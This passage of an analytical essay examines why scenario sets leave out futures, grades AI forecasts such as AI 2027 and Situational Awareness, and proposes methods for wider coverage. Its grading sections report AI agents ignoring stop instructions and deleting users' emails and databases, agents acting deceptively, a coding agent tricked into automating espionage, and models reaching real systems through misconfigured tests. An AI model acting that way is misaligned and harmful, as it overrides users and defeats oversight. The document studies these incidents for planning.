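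*Global Discontinuity* (2023), which Raskin wrote with six others, adds two more reasons why scenarios leave out shocks: the belief that they average out in the long run, and scientists' reluctance to speculate. It also cites modellers who have added shocks, including a pandemic and a collapse of the internet, to climate scenarios that were otherwise smooth, so leaving shocks out is partly a choice.

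The belief that shocks average out is sometimes reasonable. Many analysts thought the recession after 2008 was too short to affect long-term patterns. They may be right for a question about the year 2100, but the recession did upset British energy scenarios. Raskin and the other six define a discontinuity as a lasting change in how a system works, not a disturbance from which it recovers. Yet their main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, and most economies were growing again within two years. They also call continuity "arguably the least plausible" future. That makes sense if continuity means no breaks anywhere in the world, but it is often the best guess for any one border or institution over a decade.

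### Living in several scenarios at once

The border example suggests a third kind of omission, the mixture, in which different scenarios come true in different places or in different parts of life. Raskin and Swart found one when they returned to a set of scenarios they had helped write in the 1990s for the Global Scenario Group, an international team of natural and social scientists formed in 1995. The set had three types of future with two versions each. They asked which of them the world was living in by 2020, and their answer was "all of them".

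| Type of future | Versions | What they saw in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Worlds: present patterns continue | Market Forces; Policy Reform | Faith in markets and technology; the Paris climate agreement |
| Barbarization: crises get out of control | Fortress World; Breakdown | A wave of authoritarianism; state failure and regional conflict |
| Great Transitions: values and institutions change deeply | Eco-Communalism; New Sustainability Paradigm | Environmental movements; small social experiments |

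Presenting scenarios as separate stories makes it easy to miss that several can happen at once. Writers make the stories as different as they can, readers ask which one is coming, and planners test a strategy against one story at a time, as if the whole world would follow it. If an insurer works in five independent regions, each equally likely to follow any of three scenarios, the chance that all five follow the same one is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or about 1 per cent. Trade and politics tie real regions together, so the true figure would be higher, but the insurer should still expect to operate in two or three scenarios at the same time. A single head-office policy that works in each scenario alone might not work when regions follow different ones.

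Mixtures also help explain why global models look so smooth. A civil war can destroy a country's economy and hardly show up in world economic growth. An aid agency in that country can therefore be right to see a break in the same year that someone planning from the world total is right to see continuity.

"All of them" calls for caution, though, because the scenarios are so broad that signs of each could probably be found in 1920 as well as in 2020, and because both judges had helped to write them. Raskin and Swart say that the proportions vary across space and time but don't estimate them. Without estimates, a mixture of scenarios fits any outcome and gives a planner little to act on.

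### Do clients decide what is left out?

Not all the cases fit the simplest explanation, that stories leave out dull outcomes and models leave out dramatic ones. British energy modellers overlooked a very dull outcome, that most households would keep their gas boilers. The Hart-Rudman commission reviewed 20 national-security studies, all of which tended to extrapolate, even though eleven had used Shell's story-based method or a variant of it.

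Another common explanation is that each set keeps the futures that its commissioners and readers find worth discussing. Managers who want their usual thinking challenged get dramatic scenarios, while governments that have to agree on a text get scenarios of gradual change. If this explanation is right, the same team should leave out different things for different clients, and early drafts should contain futures that are cut before publication. If it is wrong, writers with more freedom should leave out the same things as everyone else.

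Some evidence suggests that sets leave out outcomes their readers would not accept. The IPCC's 2000 set explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, and according to *Global Discontinuity* the need for consensus among governments ruled out even imaginative titles. The American intelligence reports avoided phrases that their readers disliked. The European Environment Agency cites research in which managers rejected scenarios about threats they had no workable way to meet. A consultant who has seen that happen will probably leave such a threat out next time.

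Writers whom governments controlled less also tended to describe smooth change, which is evidence against blaming government control. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, a large study of how changes in nature affect people, was not run by governments, and its writers had more scope. They still described smooth paths from the present. The newer climate scenarios of the 2010s came out of a less formal process than the IPCC's. Some researchers asked for more disruption in them, such as "radical change in political landscapes", but had little success. *Global Discontinuity* attributes this to habits that the main participants brought from earlier work.

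Copying between studies may matter as much as clients' preferences. *Scenarios in Global Environmental Assessments* (van Vuuren, Kok and colleagues, 2012) compared a decade of such studies and found that many of their scenarios came from a limited set of families. A team that adopts one of these families also adopts its omissions, regardless of who the client is. Clients' preferences could still be part of the explanation, because the families may have survived because clients liked them.

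The best test would be to give one team the same brief from two clients, or to compare the ideas raised at the first workshop with the stories in the final report. Until someone does that, the most likely explanation is that the writers' methods and habits determine what goes into the draft, and clients mostly remove things late, by objecting to a title or a threat. Clients can still influence the earlier stage. Van Notten thought studies would benefit if organisations fostered a "culture of curiosity" about possible breaks rather than simply commissioning a report.

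### Slow adoption and fast progress in AI

People who write about AI disagree about how fast AI systems become more capable and how fast people put them to use. A set of scenarios can leave out the slow possibilities for one or the fast possibilities for the other.

Slow adoption is missing mainly from the work of people who expect AI to speed up AI research. Both endings of "AI 2027" come after the same burst of progress, and "Situational Awareness" describes only one path. No client ordered either work, which counts against the simple version of the explanation that commissioners determine what gets left out. But both works were meant to warn readers, and slow adoption, such as offices taking ten years to rewrite their procedures, is hard to present as a warning.

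Rapid gains in capability are more often missing from economic models. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.7 per cent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over by the savings measured in early experiments. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of 2023's AI, but it doesn't account for much better systems. Scenario writers can avoid both omissions. The British Government Office for Science's five AI scenarios for 2030 include both highly capable systems and a future called "AI Disappoints".

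The fullest case for gradual change is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, people's decisions to use those products, and the much slower reorganisation of work around them. American factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

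Scott Alexander and others on the "AI 2027" team answered in July 2025 with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argued that many professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to change. They also argued that slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent a rapid advance, because an AI company can use its own systems for research as soon as they work, even if no hospital or factory has reorganised.

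Progress in 2026 makes that reply much stronger. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A planner whose scenarios all had AI levelling off in 2025 is already badly prepared. The use of AI inside those companies matters most here because it shows that they adopted AI quickly, and slow adoption there would have held back further progress more than in any other industry.

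It is weaker evidence about everyone else. A computer can check a proof, and a programmer can test code within minutes, but a hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to retrain its staff and settle who is liable for errors. Hospital procedure is much more like the slow-moving variables that Tetlock and colleagues studied than AI capability is. "Little change by next year" is therefore still a reasonable first guess for hospital procedure, but it has become a bad guess for AI capability.

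Members of the two camps came close to describing this mixture in a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025. They agreed that AI systems would probably soon reach top scores on most existing tests but might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. A health minister may therefore face both hospitals that have hardly changed and an AI company whose research has sped up enormously, and would need a different policy for each.

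## What have AI scenarios left out so far?

The years that Kokotajlo described in 2021 are almost over, "Situational Awareness" is two and a half years old, and *AI 2027* came out twenty months ago. Readers have graded all three works, and Kokotajlo has helped grade the two he worked on. The grades are mostly good, but they measure the accuracy of what the works said, so finding what they left out requires a different test.

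### Grades for the 2021 story

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) is the most systematic grading of *What 2026 looks like*. It breaks the story's account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims. By the yearly figures, the evaluator judged 19 claims totally correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 totally incorrect. The share judged totally correct fell from 7 of 9 claims about 2022 to 5 of 10 about 2023 and 7 of 16 about 2024. Some decline is normal when a writer bases each year's predictions on those for the year before.

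The grades in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* took roughly an hour and were based mostly on intuition, according to the evaluator. The evaluator changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* team, who did not check all of them carefully.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, gives a rough idea of what counts as a good score. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts, each for the following twelve months, and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With half credit for partial hits, it scored 57 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo was looking up to three years ahead, which is harder, but also made many safer claims, such as the prediction in 2021 that the chatbots of 2022 would be fun but erratic.

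Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed Kokotajlo's predictions with him and called them "frighteningly accurate". He had predicted training runs costing over $100 million, American limits on chip exports, and a shift from making models bigger to letting them run longer before they answer. He overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He was right that capable AI assistants would arrive in 2025 and 2026, but he expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

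The story's biggest miss was its forecast about propaganda. In the story, AI makes propaganda more powerful every year, and by 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship. Kokotajlo told Collier that this was probably wrong, though he remains uncertain because propagandists do not publish their results. This miss makes the story less accurate but does not affect its coverage.

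### Is AI 2027 running late?

Early checks of the scenarios' accuracy were encouraging. *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the scenario's forecast with results on a test of how well AI systems operate a computer. The best score by the end of September 2025 was 62 per cent, three points below the forecast for August, and another system scored 70 per cent a few days later.

The AI Futures Project first graded its own scenario in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The team converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means changing as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

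The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within categories first to keep these from dominating. Averaging all fifteen directly gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

The individual results varied widely. The team predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's yearly revenue was running at about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports similar mistakes in a survey of other forecasters, who overestimated the score on the same coding test and predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue.

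The lowest grade, 17 per cent, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, on which everything later in the scenario depends. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, members of the team explained that they had since lowered their estimate of how large this speed-up was when they wrote the scenario. To see how this affects the grade, suppose a dispatcher believes that a train is at kilometre 30 and expects it to reach kilometre 60 in an hour. An hour later it is at kilometre 35, so it seems to have covered 5 of the expected 30 kilometres, or 17 per cent. If the train actually started the hour at kilometre 10, it covered 25 kilometres, or 83 per cent of the expected distance. It is still late, but mostly because the dispatcher had the starting point wrong.

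In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace from 65 per cent to between 70 and 90 per cent. It also removed old predictions from the grading, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the disappointing coding result no longer counted. Dropping outdated tests is reasonable, but some of the rise may come from the change in which predictions were graded rather than from progress in AI.

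The August grading also lists misses. In the scenario's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI companies and puts great effort into acquiring computing power. The team believe they would have heard by now if this had happened. They call public attention to AI their "biggest predictive error" because the survey they chose to measure it showed no progress. They think AI has nevertheless become much more prominent.

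METR, a research group that tests AI systems, then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. The figure matches 2 to the power of 0.8. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the same arithmetic turns that range into 1.2 to 2.4, so the five-month lead is uncertain. Still, under the most aggressive model that Lifland's team had in August, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was less than 4 per cent.

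In nine months, the team went from judging AI research to be far behind the scenario to judging it ahead. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had also moved his median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the whole team expected an AI better than the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development.

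An unaffiliated reader has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions, using AI agents to collect evidence and approving each change of status by hand. In April 2026 the reader rated 27 of them (51 per cent) as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as just emerging or not yet testable. Without those 22, the share confirmed, ahead or on track rises to 87 per cent. The reader also noticed that dangers such as automated hacking were arriving sooner than many of the general abilities that lead to them in the scenario.

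### Grades for Situational Awareness

Readers have also kept scorecards for Aschenbrenner's essays. One from mid-2026 rates three of eight large predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The three on track concern AI's abilities, the growth of computing power and better algorithms, and the enormous investment in data centres.

The scorecard marks one prediction wrong, that openly available models would fade as the leading companies' secrets gave America a lasting advantage. Chinese companies have instead released open models that the scorecard puts three to six months behind the best, at a much lower price. Some commenters objected that the best models are still closed. An earlier scorecard, for which an AI did most of the analysis, called revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading company would be earning at a rate of $100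 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion.

The mistake about open models probably matters more. Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down the laboratories assumes that secrecy would give them a long lead. If competitors can release something similar within months, that lead is much shorter.

### Why good grades can hide a gap

Everyone who produced these grades took sentences or numbers from the scenario and checked whether each came true. The list of 53 predictions has no row for an event that the scenario never mentions, so even if all 53 come true, we won't know how much of what mattered the scenario covered.

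Measuring pace makes such events even easier to overlook. The team measure how fast the world is moving through the scenario. Their method includes a step for checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they give no way to measure that, and the adjustment that follows changes only when the same future arrives. If events did depart from the scenario, the method would probably record this as slow progress.

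Informal critics sometimes do better at finding gaps, because they start from what they know about the world. One reader commenting on Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* greatly underestimates the civil unrest that mass job losses would cause. The scenario has a protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026 and a political backlash a year later, but hardly any disorder. The reader may be wrong, but none of the published grades could have revealed this possible gap.

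### Ten events from other people's lists

A coverage test starts from events. Most of the ten events below come from people who were recording news, accidents or business trends, not writing scenarios. "Present" and "partly" mean the same as they did for the intelligence reports. For *AI 2027*, the test uses the story up to October 2027, which both endings share.

| Event of 2025 or 2026 | *What 2026 looks like* | "Situational Awareness" | *AI 2027* |
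|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and coding agents become a very large business | Present | Present | Present |
| The chip shortage gets worse, especially for memory | Present | Present | Absent |
| A company withholds a model because it is so good at hacking | Absent | Partly | Present |
| The Pentagon blacklists an AI company that limits military use | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Hackers linked to China automate spying with an American coding agent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
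| AI agents ignore instructions or destroy users' data | Partly | Partly | Present |
| Americans oppose new data centres | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| People sue over a death and mental harm linked to chatbots | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Wrongly connected tests let AI models into real companies' systems | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| An AI model sends the police a false tip, which takes two months to come to light | Absent | Absent | Absent |

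*AI 2027* covers 30 per cent of the ten events counting only full hits, and 60 per cent counting partial ones too. "Situational Awareness" covers 20 and 60 per cent, and the 2021 story covers 20 and 40. Together, the three describe four of the events in recognisable form and another four in part, which makes 40 and 80 per cent.

These figures are close to those for the American intelligence reports, which fully covered between 9 and 38 per cent of events, depending on the list. But the intelligence analysts were looking 15 years ahead, while *AI 2027* was written less than two years before each of the events in the table. The 2021 story was written further ahead, which partly excuses its lower score.

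### Hits that arrived early

The strongest evidence for *AI 2027* is about security. In the scenario, training a model to write code also makes it a good hacker, and in January 2027 the leading company decides not to release its model Agent-2. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers said this ability resulted from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model.

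This happened nine months earlier than in the scenario. The scenario could have helped people prepare, since an official who took it seriously in 2025 would have had a year to repair old software. Unlike the company in the story, which keeps Agent-2 to itself and tells a few dozen officials, Anthropic shared Mythos with other companies so that they could fix their products.

The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon also came earlier than in the scenario, but it matches the scenario less closely. In February 2026 the defence secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to drop certain limits on how the military could use its models. A federal judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch point out that the scenario includes military contracts, security rules that push out employees who sympathise with AI safety, and a plan to use the Defense Production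 Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. They date the passage on contracts to early 2026, but the scenario sets it in late 2026, so events were further ahead of the scenario than they say.

In the story, however, the government uses these powers to help the leading company. It considers taking computers away from that company's rivals, and individual employees lose their jobs, but nobody imagines the government punishing a whole company for being too cautious while a competitor accepts the contract. A laboratory that used the scenario to prepare for dealing with the Pentagon would have worried about becoming too closely tied to the government. "Situational Awareness", where the laboratories join a government project more or less voluntarily, would have led it to the same worry.

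### Familiar dangers by another route

Several scenarios named the right actors but predicted the wrong actions. Chinese spies who want to steal the most powerful models are important in both "Situational Awareness" and *AI 2027*. AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists a campaign from November 2025 in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state reportedly tricked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, into automating 80 to 90 per cent of the group's spying. The group could use the model as a customer, so it didn't need to steal it.

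The difference between theft and misuse by customers matters to anyone with a limited security budget. Someone who had read only about theft would guard the computers that store the models, and might spend little on watching for malicious customers. The scenario makes spending little on this look safe, because its public model of July 2027 is extremely hard to trick.

The scenario also includes public hostility to AI, driven mostly by fear of job losses. The State of AI Report had forecast American opposition to data centres and graded the forecast as partly right in 2026. Aschenbrenner discussed obstacles to building data centres, but mainly permits, regulation and climate commitments. A company using his account to choose a site would have allowed time for paperwork, but might not have planned to win local support.

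The 2021 story did best on two subjects that *AI 2027* missed. One was chip supply. In the story, a new chip shortage begins in 2026, when demand overtakes factories that had only just caught up. As Collier notes, the earlier shortage never actually ended. It became especially bad for the fast memory that AI chips need, which Aschenbrenner had named as a bottleneck in 2024. In *AI 2027*, export controls make it hard for China to get enough chips, but the leading American company has no such trouble.

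The other omission is the harm chatbots can do to vulnerable users. Axios' *7 danger moments that show AI's darker side* (2026) begins with a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot drew a Florida man into delusions that ended in his suicide. OpenAI faces several suits over safety and mental health. Kokotajlo had described lonely users who believe their only friend, a chatbot, is conscious, but in his story this mainly helps explain why excitement about AI fades. In *AI 2027*, a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend by July 2027, and nobody is harmed by these friendships. The team also expected that the most alarming chatbot incidents of 2023 and 2024 would not recur, at least unless a user provoked them. OpenAI added parental controls only in response to such cases, so considering the danger earlier could have changed what companies did.

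### Accidents without a villain

The two events that all three works missed had mundane causes. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, because a configuration mistake had connected the test systems to the internet. In October it reported further unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip that a model had sent to a police site, which took about two months to be detected and reported.

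*AI 2027* comes close to the first of these. In the scenario, the safety team finds that Agent-2 could hack into other computers and copy itself if it escaped. The team asks whether the model would want to escape, but the real break-ins involved no escape. A manager who had imagined a test being connected wrongly would have checked the connection beforehand, which takes almost no effort, so the omission was damaging in the same sense as in the invented hospital example.

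The false tip did far less harm and arguably does not belong on a list of consequential events. The more serious problem is that it went unnoticed for weeks. In *AI 2027*, monitoring fails because the AI is much cleverer than its supervisors, but no such gap was needed here. A company that prepared only for a brilliant deceiver might never have asked how quickly it would notice a simple mistake.

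These two cases fit the idea that dull causes get left out because they make worse stories, but the works do include dull outcomes. In the 2021 story, AI has no visible effect on economic growth, governments pass patchy rules and enforce them poorly, and models make stupid mistakes that their makers quickly correct. In *AI 2027*, purchasing rules slow the military down, and early agents bungle their tasks.

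That last prediction was a good one, though the scenario's team expected people to laugh at the mistakes, and some were serious. Fortune (2026) describes an AI agent that began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure agents behave, and ignored repeated instructions to stop. AI Incident Database's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) records a coding agent that reportedly deleted a training website's database and its backups. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' wishes, 25 of which also involved some deception.

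The works include bungling agents, slow officials and failed products, but no laboratory that causes serious harm by setting up its own tests carelessly. One possible reason, which two examples can't confirm, is that the writers want readers to take competition and the difficulty of understanding AI seriously. The laboratories' mistakes in both Kokotajlo's stories and Aschenbrenner's essays come from these two problems, and a wrongly connected computer would illustrate neither.

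### How much depends on the list

The table includes the misconfigured tests and the police tip because their causes were undramatic, and the coverage figures depend heavily on these two rows. Without them, the three works together would fully cover 50 per cent of the remaining events and partly cover the rest.

The list also contains a bias in favour of *AI 2027*. The withheld model and the Pentagon dispute come from FutureSearch, whose forecasters had helped with the scenario's original forecast of when AI would overtake human programmers. The forecasters were looking for parallels with the story. Dropping these two events instead lowers the scenario's full coverage from 30 to 25 per cent, and its coverage including partial hits from 60 to 50 per cent.

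A different grader would also mark some cells differently. Someone might reasonably give *AI 2027* a "partly" for the accidental break-ins, since it describes a model able to carry them out, and that would raise its score counting partial hits to 70 per cent. Even if the ten events were a random sample of everything that mattered and all the verdicts were right, four full hits out of ten would be compatible with true coverage of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

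Seven of the ten events involve Anthropic or its products. The company is one of the largest in the industry, but it also publishes a lot about its own failures. As a commentary in Fortune points out, AI developers have no general duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate. It also mentions a Chinese agent that reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, for reasons the researchers never made clear. Companies that disclose less are missing from the list, so nobody can say whether the scenarios covered their accidents.

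Lists of incidents also record harms, and most of the lists used here date from before the summer of 2026, so they leave out what may be the year's most impressive development, AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics. None of the three works describes such solutions as an event of 2026. *AI 2027* mostly treats mathematics as something companies train models on because the answers are easy to check, which is also part of why AI became so good at it. "Situational Awareness" expects, only in general terms, that superintelligence will solve scientific problems that people have failed to solve for decades. Adding the mathematics to the table as a partial hit for Aschenbrenner and an absence for the other two would lower every work's full coverage.

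### What hasn't come due

Kokotajlo's 2021 story ends in 2026, but the most important claims in the other two works, such as when AGI arrives and who controls it, are about 2027 and later. The *AI 2027* team warned that these years would be much harder to predict.

The reader on Second Thoughts who expected more civil unrest also describes the scenario as two stories. In the first, things carry on fairly normally until early 2027, and in the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first right does not show that the second will happen. November's estimates make the start of the second story look more likely than it did in February, because they suggest that AI is already speeding up its own development. They provide no information about whether the Chinese government will steal a model, whether a whistleblower will go to the newspapers, or whether a committee will get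 to vote on what happens next.

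## How could a set of AGI scenarios leave out less?

Nobody can yet check today's AGI scenarios against what happens by 2030, but a team writing a new set can change how it finds and chooses scenarios. To show what each remedy adds, this section uses the example of a hypothetical government agency that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The agency wants scenarios for 2027 to 2030 and starts with a two-axis matrix.

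| | Governments cooperate | Governments compete |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | America and China agree on limits and admit inspectors | Both governments push their companies to go faster |
| Slow progress | Countries gradually adopt common safety tests | Each side blocks the other's chips and trade |

The agency plans to hire enough people to test twelve models a year, each shortly before its release. The plan looks sensible in all four stories because the companies always bring their models to the agency before selling them. The writers were thinking about governments and didn't consider that companies might do anything else.

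### Generating many combinations first

The matrix combines factors that can vary separately. It pairs fast AI progress with fast adoption in workplaces, and cooperation between governments with cooperation between their companies. If the agency separates these into four factors with two states each, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the four stories cover only four of them. In one of the other twelve, AI improves quickly while most workplaces hardly change. In another, the governments are rivals but their companies warn each other about dangerous models. Giving each factor a middle state raises the number of combinations to 81, and 65 of these have at least one factor in its middle state, which none of the original stories had.

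Analysts can then score every combination for internal consistency, for example with cross-impact balance analysis, and choose a few consistent ones that differ widely. Climate researchers have done this with 13 factors, including population, energy use and the quality of government. They gave each factor a low, medium and high trend and asked 19 experts how the trends affect one another. A computer scored all roughly 1.6 million combinations, and the researchers studied the 1,000 most consistent.

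Some of these 1,000 describe a divided world, where inventive countries cut their emissions but bad government leaves people exposed to the effects of warming. The researchers had split their experts into two panels, and both panels' judgements supported the part about government. Only one panel's judgements supported the part about invention, so a result like this can depend on which experts the analysts ask.

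The method needed 1,404 judgements, but experts at a workshop made 108 in an hour or less, so a complete set takes only about 13 hours of experts' time. Its weak point is the list of factors. The researchers surveyed 25 experts and dropped any factor that fewer than about a quarter of them picked, so unusual factors never entered the combinations.

### Generating chains of events

A combination describes an end state but not the events that lead to it. Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene to produce that chain of events as well. It uses a logic solver, a program that searches for every arrangement that satisfies a set of rules, rather than a language model. The analyst lists the possible events, what each one requires, the actors and their goals. The analyst also chooses which outcomes matter and how many events a chain may have. The solver then returns one chain for each distinct outcome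 it can reach.

The rules replace a workshop's judgement about what makes a good scenario. Every action must serve the actor's aims, respond to another actor's action, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. Events must connect with one another, and the ending must differ from what the organisation expects.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the software on China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. They gave it 65 types of event, took the countries' relations mostly from a week of news, and allowed five events per chain. The solver found eight outcomes, and five of the 15 possible pairs of countries were at war in at least one of them. Three pairs fought over the next five years, and all three were among those five: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three in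 66 of 3,003 cases, or about 2 per cent of the time.

That comparison overstates the software's skill, because no informed analyst would choose at random. Iran was already hostile to Israel and the United States at the start. The researchers also built the model after the wars had begun, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a separate test. The stories are also less accurate than the outcomes. In the chain that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support, but in the real war Iran supplied Russia with drones.

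The solver's omissions are easier to trace than a workshop's. In the first test, no chain of five events included both the Russia–Ukraine war and the Iran–US war, which were under way together in June 2025. Allowing seven events added that outcome. The rule about challenging expectations removed the outcome in which none of the 15 pairs went to war. In a second test, on shipping, the solver produced a scenario in which an accident blocked the Panama Canal and ships went around South America. In reality, a drought restricted the canal, and the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail, an option the researchers hadn't put in the model.

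That last omission is the easiest to fix, because users can switch off any rule. An agency that wants to keep dull outcomes should switch off the rule that removes them. It would also have to think to list events such as "a company uses its strongest model only internally". The solver can find several routes to that event if someone lists it, but otherwise even a very long search won't find any.

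### Looking for futures in which the plan fails

An agency with a long list of possible futures still has to choose which ones to write up. Scenario discovery is a method for choosing them by their effect on a plan. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, both at RAND, set out the method in 2010 and tried it on a proposed US renewable energy standard. Analysts first decide what would count as failure, then simulate the plan under thousands of combinations of uncertain conditions. An algorithm looks for a few simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes, and writers turn those conditions into stories.

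A small version for the agency is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose there will be between two and six leading companies, each producing between one and six new models a year. The companies will either submit their strongest models for testing before release or keep them for their own use. That makes 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 possible futures. The agency's plan fails if more than twelve models arrive in a year, or if the companies don't submit their strongest ones.

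The plan fails in 13 of 30 futures if companies submit their models, and in all 30 if they withhold the strongest ones. Two conditions account for most of these 43 failures.

| Condition | Futures that meet it | Failures among them | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep their strongest models for their own use | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| Companies submit their models, and at least four of them produce at least four a year each | 9 | 9 | 21% |
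| Either of these | 39 | 39 | 91% |

Good conditions include most of the failures and few of the successes, and are simple enough to explain. The first condition, that companies keep their best models to themselves, deserves a story. No one would have found it from the original matrix, because it could happen whether progress was fast or slow, and whether or not governments cooperated. It is also a realistic worry, because Mills found people at Anthropic and OpenAI already debating it.

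The count only shows where the plan is weak. It doesn't mean that the plan has a 43 in 60 chance of failing, because it weights every future equally, as if all were equally likely.

Most of the evidence for scenario discovery is about how useful people find it. The Californian water managers valued it for choosing between plans, but their ratings can't show whether it would have covered the events that later mattered.

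The main difficulty is the simulation. RAND's review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that no model with validated parameters yet links AI's abilities to its effects on society. The agency can count models and testers fairly reliably. But a labour ministry that wanted to simulate how voters would respond to mass unemployment would have to guess most of the numbers, and the conditions it discovered might reflect those guesses.

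### Starting from what has already happened

Experts asked for the most important factors in AI's future are unlikely to mention a badly configured test computer. A team can include such causes by building scenarios from real incidents. It takes an incident, removes the names and asks what allowed it to happen. It then asks what would follow if the same thing happened on a larger scale, more often or to somebody else.

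If the agency considered Anthropic's wrongly connected tests, it would quickly think of an uncomfortable scenario in which one of its own tests lets a model into a hospital's computers and companies then refuse to lend it any more models. The agency could make this much less likely by isolating its test computers, which costs little.

The agency could also reach the same story by working backwards from the harm. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recommend the fishbone method, in which a group starts with a harm and repeatedly asks "how might that occur?" The harm here could be that companies no longer let the agency test their models. A group asking how that might happen would soon suggest an accident during testing, a leak of trade secrets or a lost court case. Koessler and Schuett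 advise companies to combine several techniques.

The ten events of 2025 and 2026 can't show whether building scenarios from incidents improves coverage, because a set built from those incidents would include them. A fair test would build the set from incidents up to a certain date and compare it with what happened afterward. The approach also depends on what companies disclose, and it is little help with developments that have no smaller precedent. For example, a list of AI accidents from 2024 would not have suggested that AI would soon solve famous problems in mathematics.

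Asking more kinds of people can also widen the range of scenarios. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators in Europe to write short scenarios about how generative AI might harm the news. The three groups expected different harms, and a team of only AI researchers would probably have missed some of them.

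Kieslich and colleagues asked for a story with characters, a plot and a negative impact, and offered a bonus for the best tenth, judged partly on creativity. These instructions would have discouraged dull outcomes. Someone who expected newspapers to use AI for little beyond weather reports had no reason to write that. A team that wants dull futures should ask for them, perhaps by paying for the account that turns out closest to events.

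### Letting factions play themselves

Role-play can correct scenarios that treat a government or company as a single decision-maker. The organisers give each player a faction with its own aims, powers and information. For the agency, the players could be a company's safety team, its sales department, the finance ministry, the defence ministry and the agency itself. They make decisions in rounds, and an umpire works out the consequences. The organisers repeat the game with other players, since a single game produces only one of the possible outcomes.

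Role-play has some experimental support. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared ways of predicting decisions in six real conflicts. People who only read a description were right 28 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent, and groups that acted out the roles 64 per cent. Green gave people a short list of possible decisions, however, so the experiment doesn't show that role-play can add an answer nobody had listed.

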